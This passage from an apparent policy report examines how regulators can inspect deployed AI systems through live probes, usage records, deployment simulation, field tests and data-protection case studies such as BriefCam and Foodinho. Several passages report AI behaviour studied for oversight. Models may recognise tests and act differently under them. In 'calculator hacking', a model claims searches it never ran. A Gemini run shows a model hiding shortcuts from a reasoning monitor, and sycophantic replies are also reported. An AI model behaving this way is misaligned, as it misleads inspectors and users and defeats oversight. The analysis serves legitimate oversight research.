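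A regulator can get much of the benefit of both unannounced and announced inspections. It can test the public chat window without telling anyone, then announce a visit and ask for the settings history and usage records from before the announcement. If the firm changed the system prompt the day after the letter arrived, the history should show it, provided the firm keeps one and nobody has altered it. The inspector can also keep the exact test cases secret until the day of the visit. The European Commission can have a provider stop logging the Commission's access, which serves a similar purpose.

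Making an inspection a surprise does not make the lender's assistant less likely to recognize a test. The assistant receives only customers' messages and the data that the software fetches for them, so it would not receive a letter from the regulator to the compliance department. An agent that reads the firm's email and calendars could find the announcement there. Before testing such an agent, an inspector should check which of the firm's messages it can read.

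### Does live inspection avoid test recognition?

Past usage records largely avoid the problem of a system behaving differently under inspection. If a customer wrote to a lender in March about missed repayments, an inspection in June could not have affected the system's reply. The inspector has to exclude the firm's own test conversations, which may be in the same records and make the results look better.

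Models also sometimes suspect a test during real use. Li and colleagues had models score real coding sessions on whether they were tests. The average ranged from 0.41 for sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.60 for sessions with Gemini models, so the models were close to undecided, even though every session was genuine. The records are no less trustworthy for this, because if false suspicion makes an assistant more careful with a real customer, that customer does get the more careful answer, and the inspector is right to count it.

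New probes are less certain to show the system's usual behavior, even when the system is live. The model may receive the real system prompt, tools and account history, which make the situation more convincing than a laboratory test. But the inspector writes the messages, which can still look artificial. Zhou and colleagues studied simulated customers that gave all the details at once and stayed polite throughout, and a model might well associate these habits with tests. Evaluations built from real conversations should look more natural, although the model's answers are new and nobody acts on them.

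Agents are harder to test than chat assistants. To find out whether an agent would misuse a permission, an inspector has to give it an opportunity, and a password left in plain view may look like a trap. More realistic tests can be dangerous, as AISI's test of Mythos 5 with internet access showed, and AISI no longer enables that access by default. An inspector who tests an agent on a firm's live accounts would also need to strictly limit what the agent can reach, but that limit may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

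A regulator could compare a system's behavior in probes with its records of ordinary use, as Volkswagen's investigators compared emissions in the laboratory and on the road. Suppose the lender's assistant offers help in 95% of probes with a distressed customer but in only 60% of similar conversations from the month before. The gap might arise because the assistant detects that it is being tested, or because customers describe their troubles less clearly than the inspector did. Rewriting some probes in customers' own style would help separate these explanations. If the offers then fall to 60%, the wording made the difference, though the inspector still couldn't tell whether the old wording had looked like a test or had been easier to understand.

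Many faults occur whether or not the model recognises that it is being inspected. If the lender's software discards the early messages in a long conversation, it will do so for an inspector as well as for a customer.

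## What can usage records and field tests show, and with what certainty?

An inspector who asks the lender for last year's conversations may receive tens of thousands of them, and the provider of a popular chatbot stores far more. Because nobody can read them all, companies that study their own records use language models for most of the reading. A regulator could do the same or have the company do it.

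### Reading conversations by machine

Such a study usually starts with a random sample, because the failure rate among conversations that led to complaints reveals little about the rate among all customers. Software then removes names, account numbers and other identifying details. A language model labels each conversation, for example by noting whether the customer mentioned a bereavement and whether the assistant offered a payment pause. Software groups similar conversations, and people check some of the labels against the original conversations, because a model that mislabels one kind of remark may do so thousands of times.

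Anthropic pioneered this approach with Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude (*Clio*, 2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026) sets out the steps. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, which might cover what the user asked for but leaves out personal details. Software then sorts the descriptions into clusters, each with a summary. Clio discards clusters with few users or few conversations, for instance under 50, because a summary of a small group might identify one person. Finally, another model grades each summary from 1 (contains details such as names) to 5 (entirely general).

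These steps suit a company that wants to know what people use its product for, but an inspector looking for failures would have to change some of them. The model would need to describe how the assistant responded as well as what the customer requested. The minimum cluster size is a bigger problem, since a failure that affected 40 customers in the same way could be left out of the results. Clio's developers also warned, as Rao and colleagues note, that the tool cannot establish what users intended and that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems.

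The same general approach can also measure harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website for signs that the assistant might undermine people's judgement or autonomy. In some, Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed others were persecuting them. In others, it passed definite moral judgement on people described only by the user, or wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

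Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was much higher in personal matters such as relationships. In a sample this large, that could still mean more than a thousand conversations. The problem became more common over time, but the trend alone can't show whether the model changed or people began asking about different things. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, which fits OpenAI's experience with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

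### How many conversations are enough?

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the lender's assistant gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations. A tester who runs 3,000 realistic conversations has about a 26% chance of seeing the failure, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the failure appears in none of the 3,000 conversations, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

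A million usage records would contain about 100 of these failures, although chance alone could easily make it 85 or 115. Suppose a regulator searches for them with a detector, such as a language model with a list of warning signs, that catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other conversations. The detector would flag about 1,090 conversations, of which about 90 would be real failures. Counting every alert as a failure would overstate the problem about elevenfold. At five minutes each, one person could read all the alerts in about 91 hours, which is reasonable for a serious investigation.

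The false alarm rate largely determines the workload. At 1% instead of 0.1%, the same detector would return about 10,090 alerts instead of 1,090, with the same 90 real failures among them. A second model could check the alerts before people read them. If it kept 90% of the real ones and dismissed 90% of the false ones, the 1,090 alerts would shrink to about 181, including 81 real failures. This works well only if the two models make different mistakes.

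The ten failures that the detector missed are much harder to find, because they lie among nearly 999,000 conversations without an alert. Reading a few thousand of those at random would probably turn up none. The inspector can estimate the detector's catch rate by running it on conversations with known failures. If it catches 90 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%, at least for failures like those in the test set, which will not include kinds that nobody has thought of.

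Inspectors need far fewer records to measure common failures. Suppose an inspector reads 200 long conversations with vulnerable customers, chosen at random, and finds that the assistant offered help in 60% of them. The share among all such conversations is probably between 53% and 67%, which is precise enough to show that the lender's policy has failed. But the lender may have too few records to detect a rare failure. With 20,000 conversations a year, it would expect two cases of the dangerous advice, so a year with none would prove little.

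The arithmetic also assumes that failures occur independently, and many do not. Grok's obsolete instructions were live for 16 hours, so a sample that missed those hours would have contained none of the replies they caused. An inspector who has the system's change history should therefore take extra records from the days around each change, and keep them separate from the random sample when estimating the overall failure rate.

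### Replaying real conversations

An unreleased model has no usage records, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses records from earlier models to predict how a new one will behave. The researchers cut off a real conversation with an earlier model after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. Other models grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search for new ones. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders examine its real conversations, so anyone with the data can check the predictions.

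The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four models in the GPT-5 series. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims about completed work. Some forecasts were close. GPT-5.2 misrepresented its use of tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that this rate would rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207.

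OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares simulated deployment with the company's usual tests, which include difficult prompts that caused trouble in the past. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the usual tests did so in 7, barely better than chance. The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

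The method also seriously underestimated what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a better estimate of 11 per 100,000. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than this assumption, though they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially.

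Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between their simulation and the real product, including differences in the software that ran the model. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They registered their predictions publicly before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and revised the predictions before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

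Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have exposed it before GPT-5.1's release. They showed this in hindsight and for one fairly common behaviour, so it is only modest evidence that the search would find the next new kind of misbehaviour.

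OpenAI looked for new misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies and found none. It assumed that its search would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in one of every 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The result therefore makes new misbehaviour above that rate unlikely, provided the assumption about the search is correct. However, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million, so OpenAI still uses tests that deliberately provoke rare and dangerous behaviour.

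GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones, so the replays hardly looked like tests. But conversations change over time, and a single model's rate of misbehaviour often varied more during its deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may be partly responsible. One week of records could therefore give an inspector an unrepresentative picture.

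An unreleased agent tested on live systems could do the damage the test is supposed to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a judge shown a real session beside an imitation mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and a read-only network connection, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

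The lender could use the same method when its provider announces a new model, by replaying last month's conversations through the complete assistant and comparing how often it offers help. A regulator without access to any company's records could start with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent records. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is accurate enough for deciding where to investigate further but a poor basis for a penalty.

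### Field tests with recruited users

A regulator that has no usage records yet can recruit people to use the system and observe them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The three tasks were to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, plan meals around a diet, and plan a trip. NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, with people who tried to make them fail, and with people who used them normally. It calls the last method field testing and describes its setting as "pseudo-real world conditions".

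The field testers first chatted about any topic they liked, then worked on each task until they felt they had the information they needed. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire asking how accurate the application was, whether they trusted it, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. The last question concerns the effect of the answer on what a person intends to do, which a transcript rarely contains. Seven annotators also assessed 508 conversations from the three kinds of test.

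NIST (2025) combined the results into risk scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. In its examples, a meal planner scored 6.30 with scripted prompts and 2.80 in the field test, while a television application scored 2.29 and 4.29. The scripted prompts alone would have overstated the meal planner's risk for ordinary users and understated the television application's. The meal planner may have scored worse with the script because it asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, then for someone with a nut allergy, and then "the more raw, the better", a series of requests that few real cooks would make.

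The field scores include the testers' opinions and the scripted scores do not, so the two are not fully comparable. On the annotators' judgements alone, both applications scored about 3.6 in the field test, which narrows the gap between field and scripted scores for the television application but does not reverse it. The annotators answered "unable to determine" 111 of the 741 times they considered whether an application had broken one of its rules about what to reveal or withhold.

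The testers and annotators also disagreed about the television application. The testers' answers about whether it had revealed spoilers gave it a risk score of 0, but the annotators' answers about broken rules gave it 3.26. This may be because the rules also covered withholding harmless information. Another possible reason is that people who haven't seen a series don't recognise spoilers for it, just as a borrower who has never heard of payment pauses won't notice that the assistant failed to offer one.

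NIST's testers, like most of the participants in the studies of simulated users, were given a task and had little at stake. A field test of the lender's assistant could recruit people who have been in debt, but it would be unethical to put them in debt again for the test. Such a test is therefore better for finding out how people misunderstand a system than for measuring how often it harms them. NIST has continued the programme and in September 2026 listed a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations among its publications.

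### What is missing from the records

The experts at NIST's three workshops on monitoring, about 200 of them from outside government, described many gaps in companies' records. Rao and colleagues combined the experts' remarks with a review of 87 papers. When a system runs on many separate machines, its logs may be scattered among them. The lender's inspector might get the customer's messages from one company and the record of what the assistant did to the account from another, and have no reliable way to match them. Staff may also use AI on their personal accounts, which leaves the employer with no record.

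Even with a complete log, an inspector may not be able to tell whether an answer was right. Rao and colleagues report a shortage of reliable reference answers for checking live systems. When the lender's assistant tells a customer that she can afford £200 a month, the lender may learn that this was wrong only when she misses a payment. Companies sometimes ask users for feedback instead, but many people ignore the requests, and one workshop participant warned that only unhappy users may respond.

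Harm often occurs outside the conversation. A person who follows bad advice may never return to the chat, and Sharma and colleagues could see that users seemed to adopt Claude's messages but not what happened to their relationships afterwards. Some harm is also too small to notice in any one conversation. If an assistant steers thousands of borrowers towards slightly worse repayment plans, an inspector will need account data to see the pattern. The lender has those data, so an inspector there could compare the later arrears of customers who were offered these plans with those of similar customers who were not.

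A model's written reasoning can omit what the model did, so it is incomplete evidence of the model's intentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

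A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. An inspector who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving when it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The figures come from a small run that did not contribute to any product, and they do not estimate how often deployed models hide shortcuts.

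Several of the measurements by Williams and colleagues depend on a model's intentions appearing openly in its reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. When graders assessed the WildChat replies without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. A record of actions is often better evidence than reasoning, as it was with Replit's agent. For example, an inspector should be able to detect calculator hacking by comparing the browser's log with the model's claim to have searched.

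### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and few expect an official to read what they write. A borrower who mentioned a suicide attempt to the lender's assistant did not agree to share it with a regulator. Deleting her name may not protect her, because anyone who knows her could recognize her story. Research cited by Rao and colleagues found that tools for detecting personal information mostly missed the sensitive content of sexually explicit chats. They also cite a warning that the times and details of activity can help identify a user even when the account number does not.

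Summaries reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it. *Clio* acknowledges that several of its safeguards could fail on the same piece of information, and that a summary could expose something sensitive about a community without naming any members. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from such summaries. A regulator should therefore treat even summaries as confidential.

These are strong reasons against handing over complete logs, but an inspector can do most of the inspection without them. The firm can run the regulator's detector on its own computers and report the counts. In the example of a million records, people would then read about 1,090 conversations, roughly one in a thousand, and could do so at the firm without taking copies. The regulator itself would have to choose the sample and test the detector, because a firm that controlled both would be choosing the evidence.

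Relying on consent would protect privacy better but make the findings less accurate. OpenAI's study used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT setting for conversations people do not want to keep. People with the most sensitive problems may be the most likely to refuse, so a study of consenting users could miss the failures that most harm those who refuse.

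Customers also benefit if someone discovers that the assistant has stopped offering them help, and the lender already holds their conversations. If the system logs each offer of a payment pause, an inspector can compare how often the assistant made offers in long and short conversations without reading any of them. The inspector can then read some of the long conversations only if offers were rarer in them.

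## What have data protection inspectors found on site?

The conversations that the lender stores are personal data, so a data protection regulator can already demand to see them. Article 58 of the GDPR lets each national authority audit an organisation, order it to supply information, obtain any personal data the authority needs for its work, and enter the organisation's premises to reach the equipment that processes the data. Because these powers cover any organisation that handles personal data, they apply to the lender, unlike the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

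National law sets out inspectors' powers in detail. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, can send questions and request documents, examine a website or app online, summon people to a hearing, or visit in person. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can serve an assessment notice, which requires an organisation to let inspectors in, show them documents and equipment, let them watch it process personal data, and make staff available for interview. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a power to require a report from an approved expert and created interview notices, which can compel current and former staff to answer questions.

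### Facial recognition in French police software

On 14 November 2023 the investigative news site Disclose reported that France's interior ministry had used video analysis software from BriefCam since 2015, and that the software could recognise faces. Such software searches recorded footage for, for example, a certain vehicle or a person matching a description. French law allows these searches in criminal investigations if a magistrate authorises them, but it does not allow the police to identify people in public places by their faces.

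According to the CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), the CNIL opened a case the day after the report appeared and sent the ministry a questionnaire on 6 December. The ministry replied on 18 March 2024. On facial recognition, it cited a February 2023 instruction in which the head of the national police had reminded the services using the software that using any such function was prohibited.

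In May the CNIL visited the criminal police in Paris and the criminal intelligence unit of the gendarmerie. The gendarmerie is a separate force, and the instruction had gone to services of the national police. Staff at the gendarmerie unit told the inspectors that BriefCam had added facial recognition in an update, though the ministry had not asked for it. They had used it once, during the riots of summer 2023. They also played it down, saying it worked more like a search for people of similar appearance and would even accept a photo taken from behind.

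The inspectors could not check this, because the unit had removed the software in March on the gendarmerie's orders. The CNIL does not accuse anyone of hiding evidence. However, an internal note sent after the visit cast doubt on the staff's account, because it appeared to confirm the use of facial recognition to find a person in a video. The note is dated January 2023, before the riots, which is probably a mistake. The CNIL concluded that the use was illegal.

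The inspectors could probably have learned of the new function from BriefCam's release notes or a copy of the software, but not that anyone had used it. The gendarmerie might have made the same admission in reply to a more pointed written question. The visit helped because the inspectors spoke to the people who had worked with the software, though a log of the searches would have been better evidence than the users' memories.

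For years, regulators also had very little documentation to read. The national police had used BriefCam products since 2015 but did not send the CNIL the legally required compliance undertaking until December 2023, a month after the Disclose report. The assessment of the risks to people's rights followed in January 2024. Paris police had still not assessed two other programs when the CNIL issued its decision.

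The CNIL gave the ministry two months to make facial recognition unusable in all software of this kind. It suggested that an administrator disable the function and that the ministry receive an automatic alert if anyone switched it back on. The CNIL's summary of the case, *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024), describes the known use of facial recognition as apparently isolated. The CNIL also checked eight municipalities and found no facial recognition there, but sent six of them formal notices over other faults. French law generally forbids using software to automatically detect suspected offences such as illegal parking, but some of the eight were doing this.

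Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has come to the same view of written bans. Its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) reports many cases in which staff put personal data into public AI tools against their employer's rules. The employers reported these breaches themselves, and most had already issued guidelines and made staff aware of them. Datatilsynet now expects organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical limits where possible and to check that their rules work, for instance by logging staff's AI use and making spot checks. Yet it closed its own case on the municipality of Kerteminde based on written answers. Those answers described sensible precautions, including restricting staff to one AI tool, but could not show whether staff obeyed the ban on entering personal data.

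### The message to a dead rider

Foodinho is the Italian subsidiary of Glovo, a Spanish company whose riders deliver food and other goods. Its platform ranks riders, assigns orders to them and suspends their accounts. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, first inspected the company in July 2019. According to the Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the inspectors found that the platform scored riders to decide who could book shifts first. The riders' privacy notice did not mention automated scoring. The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021.

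The second case began after a rider had a fatal road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery for Foodinho. Two days later the platform sent his account a message saying it was inactive because he had broken the terms and conditions. Newspapers published the message, and the Garante asked a specialist unit of Italy's financial police to investigate. Inspectors spent six days at the company between December 2022 and July 2023. Staff operated the platform in front of them and exported records for them to take away.

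The Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) explains how the message came about. An employee had deactivated the account by hand to stop anyone else from using it. The platform required a reason from a fixed list that did not include death, so the employee chose "other". Foodinho blamed the message on human error. The Garante disagreed, because the platform sent the same text whenever an account's status changed, whatever the reason. The employee had not known how the platform generated these emails, since the parent company in Spain was responsible for that.

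The fault therefore affected far more people than the rider who died. Foodinho blocked accounts for reasons as minor as an expired document, and riders could get their accounts back by sending a new one. Foodinho's standard message didn't mention this and said they had broken the rules. The company had also followed this procedure before. In an internal chat about the dead rider's account, a manager suggested doing "as for the others".

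An accurate description of the platform's notification settings would have exposed this fault, as would deactivating a test account. Examining the scoring method would not have exposed it, because the message came from a different part of the platform. Foodinho's explanation to the Garante misidentified the cause, and the people who worked with the platform every day could not identify it correctly either.

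### What the exported records contradicted

During the visit of 28 February 2023, an analyst at Foodinho queried the platform and found 6,369 deactivated and 53,861 blocked accounts for 2022. About 36,500 riders had made at least one delivery that year. These totals mattered because the Garante could compare them with an expert report that Foodinho had commissioned, although the company could have sent the totals in a letter.

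The report was supposed to prove that people made the decisions about riders' accounts. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people extra rights, such as having a human reconsider the decision, when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The expert argued that the number of deactivations was low enough for staff to have handled each one. He counted 3,768 between 1 March and 20 December 2022, or about 13 a day. The platform's total for the whole year works out at about 17 a day. Staff also had to deal with riders whose accounts the platform had blocked, which happened almost 150 times a day on average.

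The way the report selected its cases was a more serious flaw. The exported files included the database query behind the figures, which selected only deactivations linked to a staff member's email address in a particular format. It would have missed any account that the platform deactivated automatically. The expert's evidence that staff checked new riders' documents had a similar weakness. It relied on the average number of documents checked in a given time, which looked manageable, but the detailed records included peaks well above the pace that the expert himself considered possible for a person.

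This evidence does not prove that nobody reviewed the deactivations. The Garante concluded that Foodinho had failed to show meaningful human involvement in at least some types of case, and that the blocks were fully automatic. A regulator would have had difficulty challenging the expert's report from the report alone. With the query and the data, it could have done so from an office, but it would first have had to know that they existed and ask for them.

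The records also contradicted Foodinho's explanation of why riders lost their accounts. During the inspections, the Garante noticed that the platform's list of reasons for deactivating riders included "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments", the latter for riders who often turned down orders. Italian law forbids platforms from excluding riders for refusing work. Foodinho wrote in March 2023 that the two reasons appeared in the software, which Glovo supplies to all its subsidiaries, but that nobody used them in Italy. However, the data its own expert had analysed showed that staff had deactivated riders in Italy and recorded these reasons. Foodinho removed both options in February 2024.

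This finding depends on usage records more clearly than the others do. Foodinho's written answer was wrong, but a copy of the software would have been consistent with the company's explanation, because it would have contained the two options but no evidence that staff had chosen them. The same file showed that workers at outside call centres had also deactivated riders, although Foodinho had described the centres' work as signing up riders and helping them during deliveries.

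Internal documents revealed more than the answers written for the regulator. Slides used to train staff described taking a booked shift away from a rider who turned down every order in it. An inspector who asks for training material as well as policies may therefore learn a good deal about actual practice without watching anyone work.

### How the score worked

Foodinho's "excellence score" combined four measures from a rider's last 28 days on the platform. In Florence, the number of deliveries counted for 45%, customers' ratings for 33%, work during the busiest shifts for 17%, and turning up for booked shifts for 5%. Other cities had different weights. Recent days counted for more than earlier ones.

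The platform also rescaled each measure, and the total, relative to the other riders in the city. A rider's result *x* became 5 × (*x* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*), where *L* and *H* are the lowest and highest results in the city. In an example that Foodinho gave the inspectors, the lowest result is 4 and the highest is 5. A rider with 4.5 out of 5 then gets 2.5, and a rider with 4 out of 5 gets 0.

Foodinho's staff told the inspectors the weights, so a written answer could have contained them. Access to the scoring method would have been better, because an examiner could have tested it with different riders and cities. But neither the weights nor the scoring method would have revealed the effect of a low score, which depended on the supply of shifts. Foodinho maintained that riders were free to book the shifts they wanted, but its booking data showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up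 every day. Riders with low scores could book only after the others, so they lost work.

### The couriers' app

In July 2023 the Garante received a report about the riders' app, and inspectors returned to Foodinho later that month. The decision does not say who sent the report. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* describes the role of Reversing.Works, a group that reverse-engineers apps. Its researchers posed as a courier, ran the app on a modified version of Android that exposed its hidden behaviour, and analysed the data it sent over the network. They found that the app tracked riders outside working hours and passed information about them to companies that riders had not been told about.

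The inspectors confirmed much of this from inside the company. Google Maps, which Foodinho had built into the app, collected a rider's position on its own schedule, even when the rider was not on a shift. While preparing its answers, Foodinho found that the app had also permanently allowed Braze, which sent messages to riders on Foodinho's behalf, to collect their precise location. Braze collected it even when the app was closed, until Foodinho fixed this on 22 August 2023. The privacy notice had told riders that Foodinho received their position only during deliveries.

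Outside researchers found the tracking by examining Foodinho's app, without the company's cooperation. Foodinho's documents could not have revealed it, because the company's own staff did not know about it. Testing the scoring method would also have missed it, because the tracking came from other companies' code inside the app. The researchers could not see what happened to the data on Foodinho's computers, and the Garante needed access to the company's systems to find that out.

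Through that access, the inspectors found an unexpected "rating" in the data passing between the app and Foodinho's systems. It was separate from the excellence score, and the company's representatives did not know what it meant. By the next day they had established that it was left over from an earlier version of the app. Since 2021 the system had given every rider in Italy the same value, 4.5. Foodinho's database also held another rating, calculated from customers' feedback and intended for a way of organising shifts that the company does not use in Italy. Foodinho had been unaware that it was keeping these scores on its riders, though the Garante found no sign that either had affected anyone's work.

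The inspectors also tried to open the privacy notice from the riders' login page and from the app, but the links did not work. Foodinho traced the fault to a mistake made while moving the page to new software, which had left it unavailable for about a week. Reading the notice's text in a file would not have revealed this problem, just as it would not show that a notice is hard to find, which the Irish regulator warned against.

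Some of what the Garante learned came from Foodinho's written answers. The company volunteered that its facial recognition check, meant to stop people from lending out their accounts, had a fault that could block riders without justification. It had suspended the check in July 2022 for that reason. But it had not added the problem to its October 2020 risk assessment, so an inspector who read only the assessment would have missed it.

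The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024, two years after the rider's death. Most of the unlawful practices were still going on then, despite the 2021 fine. The Garante also ordered the company to check its algorithms' accuracy regularly, train staff, and allow them to disregard the software's decisions.

### Audits by agreement in the UK

The ICO's work on recruitment software was more cooperative. From August 2023 to May 2024, it audited companies that make AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. All the companies had agreed to take part. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools* reports that the ICO made 296 recommendations and issued 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted all the recommendations in full or in part, according to the ICO (2024).

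BCLP's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that auditors found some tools that guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some that let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics. The auditors also found that companies collected unnecessary personal data and had not tested their tools' accuracy enough. Regulators should be able to find most of these problems without watching a recruiter at work. A screenshot or user manual would show the filter. An examiner with access to the model could change the name on an otherwise identical application and see whether the inferred ethnicity changes. Regulators can find missing accuracy tests by asking the company for the results.

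The developers' material could not show how often recruiters had used the filters, or whom they had rejected as a result. Employers would usually hold those records. The audits also have limited relevance to newer systems because, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes, they left out generative AI.

In 2025 the ICO moved on to the police's use of facial recognition, starting with the forces in South Wales and Gwent. The ICO (2025) named discrimination and misidentification among the technology's risks. But it had agreed the scope of the audit with the two forces, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* reports that the audit covered staff training, how long the forces kept data, and their risk assessments, and did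 not focus on the technology itself. The ICO found a high level of assurance that the forces' procedures complied with the law, but this gives little indication of how often the cameras picked out the wrong person. In a survey cited in the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), people most often named accuracy as an important factor in regulating this technology (53%).

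Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that by August 2026 the ICO had audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, including some on checking accuracy and reducing bias. The ICO found inconsistent compliance, with better results for live cameras than for searches of stored images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

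The ICO audited Essex Police's use of live facial recognition and found a reasonable level of assurance in its data protection. It noted that a working group and a senior board were monitoring the risks of inaccuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the force paused its live cameras because of early research findings. The force has since published three University of Cambridge studies, which examined the technology's accuracy, the make-up of the watchlists and the effect on crime. The pause doesn't contradict the audit, and may even mean that the monitoring worked. But the audit could not have replaced the field studies, because it assessed whether the force was managing the risk of errors and did not measure the errors, as the studies did.

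### How far do these cases apply to alignment failures?

Several of these failures fit the definition of alignment-relevant failures, although no language model was involved. Foodinho itself said that the dead rider should not have received any message, so the platform had not done what its operator intended. The French police software gained a function that its users' superiors had forbidden. The recruitment filters, however, presumably worked as their developers intended, so comparing them with those intentions would not have revealed the legal problem.

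Foodinho's platform followed fixed rules, so inspectors who saw it send the message once could know that it would do so again. They would need a large sample of conversations with the lender's assistant, which fails only in some of them. They would also have to allow for test recognition, which was not a problem with BriefCam or Foodinho's scoring formula. These cases are therefore no evidence that inspectors could catch a model that behaves well only when it picks up signs of a test.

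The checks on human oversight apply almost unchanged when a language model, rather than a formula, produces the cases. The Garante compared the number of decisions with what staff could plausibly have reviewed, and an inspector at the lender could do the same. If three specialists each work seven hours and close 400 cases between them in a day, they have about three minutes for each case, which is hardly enough to read a forty-message conversation and decide what to do. The inspector should also find out how the firm selected the cases in any study it offers as proof of human review.

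The search for forgotten components also applies well to AI agents. Foodinho had inherited a rating, two unlawful blocking reasons and a tracking function from its parent company and suppliers. A deployer that builds on someone else's AI agent might similarly inherit tools or permissions. In the PocketOS case, the founder did not know that a token could delete data. An inspector may find such components and permissions by asking staff to explain every field and permission on the screen, especially if nobody can answer.

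But the inspectors in France and Italy had help knowing where to look. Journalists exposed the police software, newspapers printed the message to the rider, and a report from outside prompted the inspection of the app. Inspectors found the unused rating and the false statement about blocking reasons only because they were already there. A tip-off about the lender's vanishing offer of help is much less likely, since customers may not notice that anything is missing. A regulator would have to choose the lender for inspection without one. Authorities also chose to publish these cases, which do not show how often a visit finds nothing or misses a fault.

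Inspectors can also arrive too late. The CNIL visited the gendarmerie six months after the Disclose report, and by then the software was gone. Grok's obsolete instructions were live for 16 hours. Inspectors who arrived six months after such a failure could study it only through records the company had kept.

Data protection law also limits what inspectors may ask about. The Garante treated the message to the dead rider as a breach of the duties to process personal data fairly and accurately. The same reasoning might cover an assistant that tells a borrower something false about her own account. It fits less well when the assistant gives only correct facts but fails to offer a payment pause. Whether the lender treated that borrower fairly is mainly a question for a financial regulator.

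## What can financial conduct supervisors demand and observe?

In the UK, a company that lends to consumers or collects their debts needs authorisation from the FCA, which brings continuing duties. The FCA's Principle 11 requires every authorised firm to deal with its regulators openly and cooperatively and to disclose anything those regulators would reasonably expect to know. The FCA can therefore ask how a debt-collection chatbot treats vulnerable customers before anyone suspects a problem. The French and Italian data protection inspectors mostly started from a news report or a tip-off.

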